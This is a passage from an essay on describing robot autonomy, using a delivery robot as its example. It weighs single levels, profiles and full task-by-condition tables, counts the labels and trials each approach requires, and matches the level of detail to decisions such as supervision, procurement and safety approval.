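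The table of 80 labels answers most of the argument from many functions, since steering and choosing a route can have different levels. It also answers the argument from changing states, because the level can change at nightfall. Both arguments show that a single label misdescribes a robot when its 80 labels differ, but not that any of the 80 is wrong.

A scale can also have as many classes as its users want. If a robot's success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, dividing that range into 100 equal classes places the rate within half a percentage point of the middle of its class. A thermometer that shows tenths of a degree divides a continuum in the same way. Autonomy can therefore be a continuum, as the Defense Science Board claims, and still be sorted into classes, provided there are enough of them.

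Producing more labels takes more trials. At 300 trials per label, 80 labels require 24,000. Adding a fourth condition with two values, such as whether the street is crowded, doubles the number of labels to 160. With ten such conditions, there are 1,024 states and 10,240 labels, which would take over three million trials.

The table gets even larger if tasks depend on each other. As with the surveillance drone's short list, what a level means for one task can depend on who does the others. If either a person or the robot may do each of the other nine tasks, there are 512 ways to assign them. Covering every combination for all ten tasks in all eight states would take 40,960 labels. A designer could leave out most of the combinations because they would never occur, but someone would have to identify them first.

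Finer labels do not solve every problem. If one label combines permission and ability, each cell needs a separate label for each. A table also leaves out any states its designer forgot, such as deep snow.

Dividing the tasks too finely can make the table less informative. As Johnson and colleagues observed, almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. If designers keep dividing, every cell eventually contains only "person" or "robot". The table could then be accurate but not show who notices when the subtasks don't fit together.

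A table can often be much shorter without losing information. If seven of the delivery robot's tasks have the same level in all eight states, the designer needs seven labels for them and 24 for the other three tasks, or 31 in total. If each of those three has a usual level, and they depart from it in only four cells altogether, ten levels and four exceptions are enough. SAE does something similar when it pairs a level with a design domain.

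### When to use a level, a profile or a full table

The right amount of detail depends on the decision that someone has to make.

| Purpose | Description needed |
|---|---|
| Telling a user whether they have to watch the machine now | The current level of one function |
| Deciding whether a legal duty applies | A level based on one measure, with its conditions |
| Choosing a machine for a particular job | A profile to compare with the job's requirements |
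| Planning staff and training | A profile for each phase of the work |
| Designing screens and controls | A coactive table for the tasks that people and machines share |
| Approving a machine for dangerous work | A full table for the tasks that could cause serious harm |

A level is enough when the decision has only a few possible answers and depends on one thing. The nurse deciding whether she can leave the robot alone doesn't need to know how well it plans its route. A hospital buying the robot needs a profile, because it has to know both how much supervision the robot needs and which corridors it can handle. A single total could hide the fact that the robot can't use the lifts.

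The full table is mainly for people who build, approve or investigate machines, and even they can limit it to what matters. If only two of the delivery robot's ten tasks could seriously injure someone, a safety inspector could ask for 16 labels covering those two and accept a single level for each of the other eight, 24 entries in all. If the robot later hits a pedestrian on a wet night, an investigator needs only the cell for what the robot was doing in those conditions. Nobody can know in advance which cell that will be, so the manufacturer has to fill in all 16 and keep a record of the robot's state as it works.
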